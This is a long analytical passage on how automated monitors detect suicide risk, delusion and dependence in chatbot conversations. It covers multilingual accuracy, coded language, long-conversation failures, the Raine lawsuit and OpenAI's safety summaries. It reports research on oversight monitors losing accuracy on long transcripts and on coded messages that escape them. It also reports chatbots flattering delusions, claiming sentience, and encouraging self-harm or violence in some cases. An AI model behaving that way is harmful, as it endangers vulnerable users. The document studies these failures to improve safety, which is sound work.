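*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The best LLM for each collection reached an F1 score between 0.84 and 0.95 for detecting depression or suicidal ideation. These scores can't be used to rank the languages, because the collections also differ in topic, size and labelling quality. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. On the Spanish posts, GPT-4o scored 0.84, while the small model Ministral 8B never scored above 0.31. This is a concern for cascades, because their first monitor is usually a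 small model.

Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back to test how translation affects the models' scores. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Identical losses in languages as different as Thai and Spanish are hard to explain, and they don't fit the researchers' statement that Spanish and Arabic suffered most. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of translation.

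*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used real calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Operators had asked callers the Columbia scale's questions, so the labels came from the callers' own answers. The calls were in Levantine Arabic, which differs considerably from standard written Arabic. The test set for high risk had 60 calls, 18 of which involved a suicide method, intent or plan.

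An LLM built for Arabic found none of the 18 calls it was meant to find. After the researchers trained it on calls from the helpline, it found 12. A general-purpose LLM trained on English translations of the same calls found 16. The difference was only four calls, and the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.93. The two tests also used different models as well as different languages, so they don't show that translating is better.

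The translation software did not fully translate 29 of the 438 transcripts into English, and the researchers left those calls out of both tests. A live system that relied on translation would have had no usable text for about one call in 15.

A classifier trained in one language can be less accurate in another. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), detectors trained in English to find false statements by language models lost between 19% and 34% of their AUC in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on one dataset. Training on all the languages together nearly closed the gap. Distress detectors probably transfer less well than hallucination detectors, because people's ways of expressing distress vary with culture as well as language.

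### Slang and context in Chinese group chats

Many suicide datasets consist of single posts, which people usually write so that strangers can understand them. A message in a group chat may be three words long and make sense only as a reply. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Chinese chats on Telegram. One person uses the words "die" and "suicide" after losing a game. Another mentions "salt" and wants to "leave", and the surrounding messages show that "salt" is a drug and "leave" means die. A monitor that had learned from single posts which words signal danger could easily flag the first person and miss the second.

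The SuiChat-CN dataset has 13,312 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. In 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts, the only signals were indirect ones such as slang, abbreviations and words that sound like the intended word. Users invent some of these to evade filters, so a fixed list of terms would soon be out of date.

The researchers asked LLMs to sort excerpts into six levels, from no risk to encouraging suicide. They then repeated the test with only the suspicious message from each excerpt. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for prompts that included a few labelled examples.

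| Model | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the chats | 84.2 | 74.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama3-8B, trained on the chats | 79.2 | 73.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that context is essential, but it helped the untrained models surprisingly little, and a few did better without it. Stronger support comes from the seven models that the researchers trained on the chats, which all did better with context, by about 3 to 9 points. The other messages seem to have interfered with Qwen3-32B's classifications until it learned how these groups talk. Models also often failed to recognise suicide attempts until they had processed most of the conversation.

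The scores may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. For part of the labelling, 17 LLMs voted on each excerpt, and the researchers discarded the 36% without a clear enough majority. Those were probably the most ambiguous excerpts, where context would have mattered most. Also, nearly half of the dataset is high-risk, a far larger share than in an ordinary group chat.

### Remedies and their limits

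The easiest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In Coley and colleagues' data, a lower threshold for Black patients would have caught more of the visits that preceded a suicide, but also caused more false alarms. Changing the threshold can't correct a model that ranks patients' risk poorly, as it did for American Indian patients. The operator also has to know each person's group, and a chatbot company usually doesn't know a user's race and may have no good reason to ask. Thresholds can also go out of date as suicide rates change. Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee (2023), in *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use*, note that American suicide rates had recently fallen among White people and risen among Black and Hispanic people.

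Training on local data has produced the best results so far. It made the Arabic model usable and let a small model beat GPT-5 on Chinese group chats. It could also improve records of deaths, since *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes software that identified suicides among Black people more accurately when it used race-specific accounts of deaths. But local data failed in the Facebook study, and Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on more diverse writing, reduced the ratio of false anger only from 2.8 to 2.6.

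Collecting such data can also endanger the people it is meant to help. The Lebanese helpline kept its recordings on site, where software transcribed the calls and removed names before researchers saw the text.

Clinicians and annotators from the group can correct labels that outsiders get wrong, but finding enough of them is difficult. Dorn and colleagues had only three annotators who spoke the dialect, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the dialect tweets. A few people also can't represent everyone in a group. De Freitas points out that Black Americans vary widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity.

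Reporting accuracy by group would show operators and the public where these problems are. Coley told Psychiatric News that health systems should audit every prediction model this way and pause before using one that works poorly for some groups. But a single fairness score isn't enough. Junias and colleagues trained one classifier with a penalty for treating racial groups differently, and scored its fairness by comparing sensitivity across groups. The score was almost perfect because the classifier caught at least 98% of depressed people in every group, but it also wrongly flagged about 85% of the people who weren't depressed.

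Small groups may also contain too few true cases to test. *HALF* (2025) describes a method that needs no extra cases. An LLM removes signs of identity from a post about suicide, and the researchers then add 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age to see whether the model's answer changes. This tests only whether a stated identity changes the model's answer, so it wouldn't reveal that the model misinterprets a dialect.

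No company that runs a large general-purpose chatbot appears to have published its monitor's sensitivity or false-alarm rate by language, dialect, race, sex, age or neurodivergence. Language would be the easiest to test first, because the company can identify it without asking users anything personal. But at OpenAI's estimated base rate, reviewers would have to read conversations from about 40,000 users to find 60 true cases in each language, or about 800,000 users for 20 languages. An LLM judge could pick out likely cases for clinicians to read, but it may miss the most cases in the same languages where the monitor does.

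## Risk that shows only over a long conversation

The accuracy figures so far mostly describe monitors that score one message or one short conversation. Many people talk to the same chatbot for months, and signs of danger can appear in four patterns. One message may be explicit. A person may get worse so gradually that no message is much darker than the one before it. A request that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous given something the person wrote earlier. Or the signs may be spread across separate conversations, as they would be if the woman who asked about the cat, her savings and the letter to her niece opened a new chat each time.

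| Pattern | Invented example | Monitor reads one message | Monitor reads one conversation | Monitor keeps information across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit message | "I'm going to kill myself tonight." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual worsening | Over 80 messages, a man goes from sleeping badly to avoiding his friends to seeing no point in anything. | Only if one message is bad enough | Yes | Yes |
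| Harmless request after a disclosure | A student writes that she wants to die. Forty messages later, she asks how to turn off location sharing on her phone. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signs in separate conversations | The cat, the savings, the choir, the calm and the letter | No | No | Possibly |

A "yes" means the monitor has the information it needs to flag the risk, though it may still fail to do so. A monitor that reads single messages would probably flag the student's statement that she wants to die, but it would treat her question about location sharing as routine.

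*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines risk that no single message reveals. It divides a conversation into turns *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each consisting of a user's message and the reply. One function, *g*(*tᵢ*), scores a turn by itself, and another, *G*(*tᵢ* | earlier turns), scores it given all the turns before it. A conversation fits the definition if the risk is real, the highest *g* stays below the threshold for single turns, and the highest *G* reaches the threshold for conversations. Whether a conversation fits therefore depends on how good *g* is. If a better classifier flagged the man's remark about seeing no point in anything, his conversation would no longer fit.

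The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a possible real example. According to the lawsuit, a 15-year-old boy told ChatGPT in late March 2026 that he was thinking about suicide. In April he asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT complied. Scheduling posts is an ordinary task, so if he had not mentioned his death, only his March messages would have made the request alarming.

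### False flags over many messages

Reading more messages also gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 (a specificity of 99.9% per message) and its errors are independent. Over 200 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over 1,000, it is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1% over 200 messages, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.995% per message.

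Some people write far more than that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusional beliefs. The histories contained about 391,000 messages, or more than 20,000 per person. If half of those came from the user, the same monitor would raise about ten false flags for a healthy person who wrote as much.

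An operator could respond only after several flags. If errors are independent, the chance of three or more false flags in 200 harmless messages is about 0.1%. But the operator would then fail to respond to someone who writes one explicit message and stops.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) ran a cascade over chatbot replies from *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. A reply was more likely than usual to get a particular flag if the previous reply had got it, and different flags tended to occur on the same reply. These findings cover only the chatbot's messages and don't separate correct flags from false ones. False flags on users' messages probably cluster too, since a novelist whose writing triggers one may trigger more while working on the same novel.

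The Sword Health study offers some evidence that a monitor's errors are not independent across turns. Areias and colleagues report a specificity of 0.96 per turn. If errors were independent, a safe conversation of 13 turns would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag, but the system wrongly flagged only 15% of safe conversations. Its errors must have clustered, or fallen mostly on harmless turns in conversations that did contain risk.

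False flags fall on fewer people when they cluster. Suppose 1,000 users each send 200 harmless messages, which produce about 200 false flags in total. If the errors are independent, the flags fall on about 181 people, nearly all of whom get one or two. If the same 200 flags fall on ten crime novelists, each gets 20 and nobody else gets any. Waiting for several flags before acting no longer protects the people who are wrongly flagged, because the novelists' flag counts look like those of someone in a long crisis.

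### The Raine case

A lawsuit against OpenAI provides a rare example of what such a count might be for a person in danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August. The figures below come from their *First Amended Complaint* and are allegations, not court findings.

The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in the conversations for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

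If these figures are right, a monitor that scored one message at a time could have detected the danger without a subtle reading of the whole history. With a threshold of 0.9, it would have raised 23 flags, and a weekly count of them would have shown the situation getting worse. At the volume alleged for April, more than 300 chats a day, a monitor with 99.9% specificity would produce about two false flags a week, so chance would be a poor explanation for 20 in a week.

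But the parents also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. By a rough calculation, flagged messages made up about 1% of the total in both winter and spring. A monitor that tracked the number of flagged messages would have shown a steep rise, while one that tracked their share of all messages might have shown almost none.

According to the complaint, a photograph from the last conversation showed the means Adam was about to use, and OpenAI's Moderation tool scored it 0% for self-harm. The object could have been ambiguous to software that scored the image alone, but hardly to anyone who had read the preceding months of messages.

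The parents' main accusation is that, after the flags, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although the company had the technology to do so. In November 2025, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used ChatGPT.

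The two accounts differ mainly over whether the same kind of reply was still enough after the tenth or hundredth time, and less over whether the risk was detected. A chatbot that recommends help more than 100 times has in some sense detected the risk, whatever the classifier's scores were.

The parents describe the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, a claim the company's logs could confirm or refute. But anyone with developer access can also run old messages through the Moderation tool, and scores produced that way would show what a classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI knew at the time.

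One death can't show how well counting flags would work in general. Nobody has published how many other ChatGPT users had 20 flags a week, or what happened to them. Since very few people who think about death nearly every day die by suicide, most of those users probably survived. Many may still have needed more help than they got.

The California court order *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among the suits in an ongoing coordinated proceeding against OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal reported that 33 such suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because product liability law sets stricter standards. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more suits and that the litigation could last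 for years.

### Ways to combine the evidence

A monitor that scores each message needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision. The simplest rule is to flag the conversation if any message scores above a threshold. This works for an explicit message, but false flags become more likely as the conversation gets longer, and the rule doesn't account for whether the risk is rising or falling.

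Averaging the scores avoids the growth in false flags but can hide an emergency. If one message scores 0.95 and 199 others score 0.01, the average is about 0.015. Averages can still be useful for judging a chatbot's general conduct. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an LLM judge rated each reply by looking only at that reply and the user message before it, and the average ratings closely tracked ratings of whole conversations. But this method can't measure how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

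A running total is better suited to gradual worsening. A plain sum would eventually flag anyone who writes enough, so it needs a correction for length. One standard method, which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and never lets the total fall below zero. Suppose the allowance is five flags a week and the alarm sounds at a total of 20. A user with three flags a week would stay at zero, while a user with 20 would add 15 each week and set off the alarm in the second week.

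#### When several weak signs add up

Whether weak signs add up to strong evidence depends on how closely they are related. Suppose each of the five messages about the cat, the savings, the choir, the calm and the letter is three times as common among people planning suicide as among others. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. At OpenAI's estimated base rate, the odds start at about 1 to 666, so they rise to 243 to 666. That is a probability of 27%, which is easily high enough to justify asking her how she is.

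But the signs are probably not independent, because a move abroad could explain nearly all of them. If the five together are only as strong evidence as two independent signs, they multiply the odds by nine, and the probability is 1.3%. A monitor that adds up scores as if the signs were independent would greatly overestimate the probability. The multipliers are invented, and an operator would need data on many real users to estimate them.

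Mishra and colleagues tested a more elaborate running score that combines how far the topic has moved from where it started, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot has become more willing to comply. They designed it to catch people who extract forbidden information step by step, so their results are only indirect evidence about detecting distress. A fixed weighted average of the three signals had an AUC of about 0.60, not much better than guessing. A small model trained only on synthetic conversations to combine the signals reached 0.92 on human-written conversations.

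#### Reading everything, or reading notes

The most thorough method is to have a model read the whole conversation. Two freely available safety models that did this had almost perfect AUCs on Mishra and colleagues' synthetic conversations. On the human-written ones, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, so reading the full text doesn't guarantee accurate detection. These figures also need caution because all the harmful conversations came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a model could score well by telling the collections apart.

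Conversation length can be a misleading clue. In another dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attempt to get forbidden content from a chatbot took three user messages, and every direct attempt took one. Software that only counted messages could tell the two apart perfectly (AUC 1.0). A distress monitor could learn a similar shortcut if the people in crisis in its training data wrote more than the others.

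Rereading the whole conversation whenever a message arrives takes a lot of computation. By the end of a 200-message conversation, a monitor that does this will have processed 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages, about 100 times as many as if it had read each once. Software can reuse some of this work from one reading to the next, but a conversation of 20,000 messages may be too long to fit into a model's input.

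As a compromise, a monitor can read a limited stretch of conversation at a time. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided chats from the gaming platform into blocks of 50 lines. This kept some context while limiting a known weakness of language models, which often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. A monitor using such blocks would see the student's question about location sharing together with her statement 40 messages earlier only if both fell in the same block.

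The other compromise is a summary, which can carry information into later conversations using few resources. Its weakness is that a person or model has to decide what to record before knowing what will matter. Few people would make a safety note about a woman who wants a good home for an elderly cat, although giving away a pet can be a warning sign of suicide.

| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
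|---|---|---|
| Highest score | One explicit message | False flags accumulate with length |
| Running total | Gradual worsening | Can count related signs as separate evidence |
| Summary | A request after an earlier disclosure, even in a new chat | Leaves out what seemed unimportant at the time |
| Full text | Any pattern within the text provided | Cost, and uneven accuracy on long texts |

An operator can combine these methods. A high score on one message could immediately display a helpline, while a slower model reads the full text of conversations whose running total has risen.

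### Testing a monitor that reads whole conversations

Areias and colleagues' cascade caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns. The gap could arise simply because a monitor has several chances to catch a conversation with several risky turns. If a conversation contains three and the monitor has an independent 57% chance of catching each, it misses all three only 8% of the time (0.43³ ≈ 0.08) and so catches at least one 92% of the time.

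The cascade's late flags also seem less worrying given how often the psychologists disagreed about when risk began. When at least two psychologists found risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same turn in 61.3% of cases, one turn apart in 13.4% and further apart in 25.4%. The cascade's first flag matched the reference label in 55.3% of risky conversations. That label was the earliest flag by any of the three to five psychologists who read the conversation, so a single psychologist scored against it would often look late too.

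Precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55 under majority-vote labels because the cascade had flagged many conversations that only a minority of the psychologists found threatening. It caught 97% of the conversations that the majority found threatening.

Accuracy did not fall as conversations got longer. The cascade caught 91% of risky conversations with up to 10 turns, 92% of those with 11 to 18, and 93% of those with 19 or more. These figures come from the results for safe conversations. A separate row in the same table lists a sensitivity of 0.89 for all three lengths, but this must be a different measure because the three groups together give 0.92.

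But only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 turns or more, and the sensitivity for that group could plausibly be as low as 77%. The median conversation had 13 turns, and the researchers kept only those that ended naturally in fewer than 50. An LLM played each patient, with instructions to share what was relevant to its backstory and then stop, whereas real people may talk for weeks before they mention what matters.

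Real chat histories can be very different from the simulated conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* counted 4,761 conversations in the logs of people with delusional spirals, or about 250 per person. The simulated conversations were realistic in that their length was close to the median of 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, and the longer half of the conversations contained at least 91% of the messages. Some of the context for a conversation was also in other conversations.

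Areias and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow risk across repeated conversations. Wang and colleagues studied real messages from Chinese group chats, but their dataset doesn't model each user's long-term history either. Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged more than 650 messages in a day, so even one day of such use would be far outside what the Sword Health study tested.

### Whether accuracy falls as the text grows

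Tests from 2026 suggest that length makes some monitors much less accurate and barely affects others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the texts in six datasets by length and compared LLM judges' accuracy across lengths. Accuracy did not consistently fall as texts got longer. In one dataset, all four models did better on moderately short texts than on the shortest or longest. In another, some did better on longer texts.

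*The Oversight Gap* (2026) controlled the content more tightly, using generated transcripts of AI agents at work that ranged from 2 to 64 turns and had the crucial detail at the midpoint. Seven models acted as monitors. When they had a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual model followed that average curve. Two models were nearly perfect on short transcripts and barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their results on short transcripts predicted the drop.

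Neither study tested monitors for distress, and spotting a detail in an agent's work differs from recognising despair. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a monitor with excellent scores on short conversations will do as well on long ones. It also suggests that single-message tests are weak evidence of safety. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, reports that Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of testing its model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, despite designing it for long conversations.

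An operator could check its own monitor in much the same way, by inserting more and more harmless messages around the risky ones in conversations that clinicians have labelled, and measuring at what length the monitor stops flagging them. It should also lengthen harmless conversations, because a monitor that flags every long conversation would otherwise seem to pass. Added messages can't imitate a real decline over months, but they would at least show whether the monitor misses a plain statement of risk when the conversation is long.

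### OpenAI's safety summaries

In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safety rules. OpenAI attributed this to the model's safety training weakening as the conversation grows. The problem is therefore in the chatbot's replies. *DelusionEval* also found that several harmful tendencies in chatbot replies became more common with longer context.

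If a chatbot's judgement weakens after hundreds of messages, monitoring also weakens, because some services rely on the chatbot as a second detector. In the Ash audit, the chatbot offered crisis resources in nearly all the cases that the classifier had missed.

OpenAI's response in May 2026 included new training and safety summaries that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but doesn't say how many days or months that is.

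OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that turning off ChatGPT's memory and personalisation does not disable safety features that use limited context from earlier conversations. This makes sense for safety, since a person hiding a plan might turn memory off. But someone who believes that each chat starts afresh may be dismayed to learn otherwise, and may then write less openly.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply.

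| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If ChatGPT had given a safe reply in 40% of the test conversations, a 50% improvement could mean a new rate of 60% or 90%, depending on whether OpenAI was reporting a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The figures also don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training.

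OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that nearly all the summaries had small flaws, or that about one in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because an error in a summary can affect every conversation until the summary expires. If a summary mistakes a novelist's character for the novelist, ChatGPT may treat an innocent question as dangerous the following week.

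OpenAI published no error rates for the system as a whole. It has not said how many users have a summary, how many of those were never at risk, or how many people at risk have none. It did report that replies in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but a small number of wrong summaries would hardly affect such a comparison.

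The summaries seem best suited to cases like the student who says she wants to die and asks about location sharing in another chat the next day. They may help less with the five messages about the cat and the letter. OpenAI hopes to connect subtle signs across conversations, but Monday's message contains nothing for a safety note to record. By Sunday, the letter might be enough to prompt a model to look back, but it would need the earlier conversations themselves rather than summaries of them.

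OpenAI is testing another way to combine signals for business customers who don't want it to keep their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The customer can keep the data on its own systems. OpenAI built this system to detect misuse, but a similar design might let a monitor follow distress over time without giving staff a store of private conversations to read.

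### Private codes

Giving a monitor more text helps only if that text contains the missing information. The Ash user who replaced words for self-harm with shapes and colours had explained the code to the chatbot. A monitor could in principle interpret the later messages if its input included that explanation, but not if it received only the latest message or a 50-line block that began after the explanation. A summary would help only if it recorded what the code meant, which a brief note that the user had "discussed self-harm" would not do.

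If a user privately decides that an ordinary phrase stands for self-harm, never explains the code, and uses the phrase just as other people do, their messages are the same as those of a person who means it literally. *The Oversight Gap* analyzes this kind of problem using the total variation distance, which measures how much two sets of possible texts differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If the two situations are equally common, the best accuracy any monitor can achieve is (1 + distance) / 2. At a distance of 0, that is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

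When the transcripts contained nothing to distinguish the two situations, the monitors' accuracy in the experiment stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns, as the theory predicted. *The Oversight Gap* concludes that a better model or a longer history would not have changed this.

Real codes are rarely that perfect. A person may use a coded phrase unusually often, or only late at night after an argument, which gives a monitor some evidence. But these patterns also have many innocent explanations, so a monitor that flagged every unusual phrase would mostly flag private jokes. A chatbot that notices such a phrase can ask the person what it means.

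## Signs of delusion, mania and emotional dependence

A monitor can detect suicide risk largely from one sentence, such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight", but no single sentence is as clear a sign of delusion, mania or dependence. "I've found a pattern in the primes that everyone has missed" could come from a student who enjoys number theory, or from someone who hasn't slept for days and plans to quit their job tomorrow to publish it.

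Delusions are hard to detect partly because of how clinicians define them. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. A monitor can observe this only if someone challenges the belief in the conversation, and chatbots often support it instead. Moore, Anthis and colleagues' *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the study of 19 people whose conversations had fed delusional beliefs, estimates that about 65% of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user.

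Mania is a change from a person's normal behavior. Forty excited messages at 3 a.m. could be a warning sign in a retired accountant who usually asks about gardening, but normal for a games designer who often works at night. Dependence is unhealthy because it harms the rest of a person's life, but people seldom tell a chatbot that they have stopped returning their friends' calls. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) warns that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop without any overtly unsafe messages.

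### Four hard pairs

In each of these invented examples, two people in very different situations could write the same message.

| Pair | Message | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist and believer | "The machine has woken up, and it chose me." | Whether the writer believes it |
| Unorthodox researcher and person with a grandiose delusion | "Physicists have had this wrong for a century." | How they react when a test fails |
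| Person being stalked and person who imagines it | "He knows where I am before I get there." | Whether it is happening |
| Heavy user who benefits and heavy user who is isolated | "I talk to you more than to anyone." | What happens to their sleep, work and friendships |

Earlier messages often show that a user is a novelist, but a novelist can come to believe the fiction. One of the 19 people began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A monitor that had correctly labeled this person a fiction writer in the first week might have dismissed the later messages as fiction.

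Most unorthodox theories are wrong, but believing a wrong theory doesn't make someone deluded. One participant became convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and another decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future. A researcher whose calculation fails will usually fix it or give up, while a deluded person explains the failure away. A monitor could look for people explaining away failures, but this behavior may be hard to label. The study had a category for chatbots explaining away evidence, and human raters' agreement on it was slightly below chance in a sample of 20 messages. That figure is rough because the sample had few clear examples.

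Moore and colleagues defined delusional messages by their content, which avoided the question of whether the beliefs were fixed. A message counted if the user seemed to believe something impossible or extremely implausible, but fiction, jokes, astrology and common religions did not count. This definition makes some cases of imagined persecution easy to classify. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, which no aircraft can do. But a former partner can follow someone home or hide a tracker in their car, and a monitor cannot check whether this happened. If it wrongly flags the message as delusional, a chatbot could treat a stalking victim's fear as a symptom.

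The amount of use isn't enough to tell the fourth pair apart. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people intensely involved in online games did better than lonely people who played casually. A man who can't leave his house might spend three hours a day with a chatbot and use some of that time to rehearse a difficult call to his sister, while another man might spend just as long because he no longer answers his sister's calls.

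### How well an LLM labelled the 19 chat histories

Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 53 codes (labels for what a message does) and reduced them to 28 over several rounds. The codes cover both the user's messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person, and the chatbot's messages, such as claiming to have feelings or telling the user that their ideas have cosmic importance.

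An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each of the 391,562 messages from 0 to 10 on every code. The threshold for a match was usually 7, but the researchers raised it to 9 for codes about suicide and violence, and a few others, to reduce false flags.

To check the labels, three people rated each of 560 messages (20 messages per code). The LLM agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the human raters. The LLM was therefore nearly as consistent as a human rater, but the raters were members of the research team who knew the codes well, and outsiders might agree less.

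The LLM also had access to only the three messages before the one it was labelling. It would have missed a user writing "let's draft a novel" forty messages earlier. The check would not reveal the resulting mistakes, because the human raters saw the same three messages and could make them too.

The LLM had already flagged half of the 560 messages, so the sample contained far more matches than ordinary text does. The other half were random messages from the logs, which are closer to what a monitor would process. In the random half, the LLM found 19 of the 25 true matches but also raised 30 false flags, so only 39% of its flags were correct.

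Agreement also varied greatly between codes.

| What the message does | Kappa, LLM and human majority | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|
| User says they feel alone or cut off | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 0.40 | 0.53 |
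| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Each row is based on only 20 messages, but the pattern is as expected from the definitions. People often state loneliness and suicidal thoughts outright, whereas a rater has to judge whether someone really believes an odd claim. The study's estimate that 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking therefore depends on one of the less reliable codes.

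A larger check shows that 20 messages can't establish much. Two researchers read every message that the LLM had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%), although the two codes had the same kappa of 0.80. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so this check doesn't measure how many the LLM missed. The high threshold probably made it miss more.

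The last row of the table suggests that a monitor should read the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is much easier to detect than a user's delusion, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious in 18 of the 19 logs. Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may talk for longer.

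A service can't assume that the chatbot will respond well when the monitor misses something. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. Most of the messages with a known model came from GPT-4o, now an old model, so current chatbots may do better.

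### Why harmed users alone can't test a monitor

All 19 participants came from a group in which something had gone wrong. The study can show how often a sign appears in that group, but a monitor's specificity depends on how often the sign appears among everyone else. For instance, all 19 expressed friendship or partnership with the chatbot, but many people who use a chatbot happily for years might do the same.

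The researchers made this problem worse by leaving out logs that did not seem to contain delusions as their codes defined them. The remaining logs contain delusional messages partly because they were selected that way, so the presence of those messages isn't evidence that the codes detect harm.

Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and are not meant to separate delusional logs from others. A proper test of whether they can do so would also need equally long logs from people who came to no harm, including novelists, amateur physicists and members of small religions. The paper recommends using the LLM labels only for broad statistics or for choosing messages that people will check.

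### How common OpenAI thinks these signs are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that these signs appear in 0.01% and 0.03% of messages, respectively. One person can count in several categories, so the user figures can't be added to get the number of people at risk.

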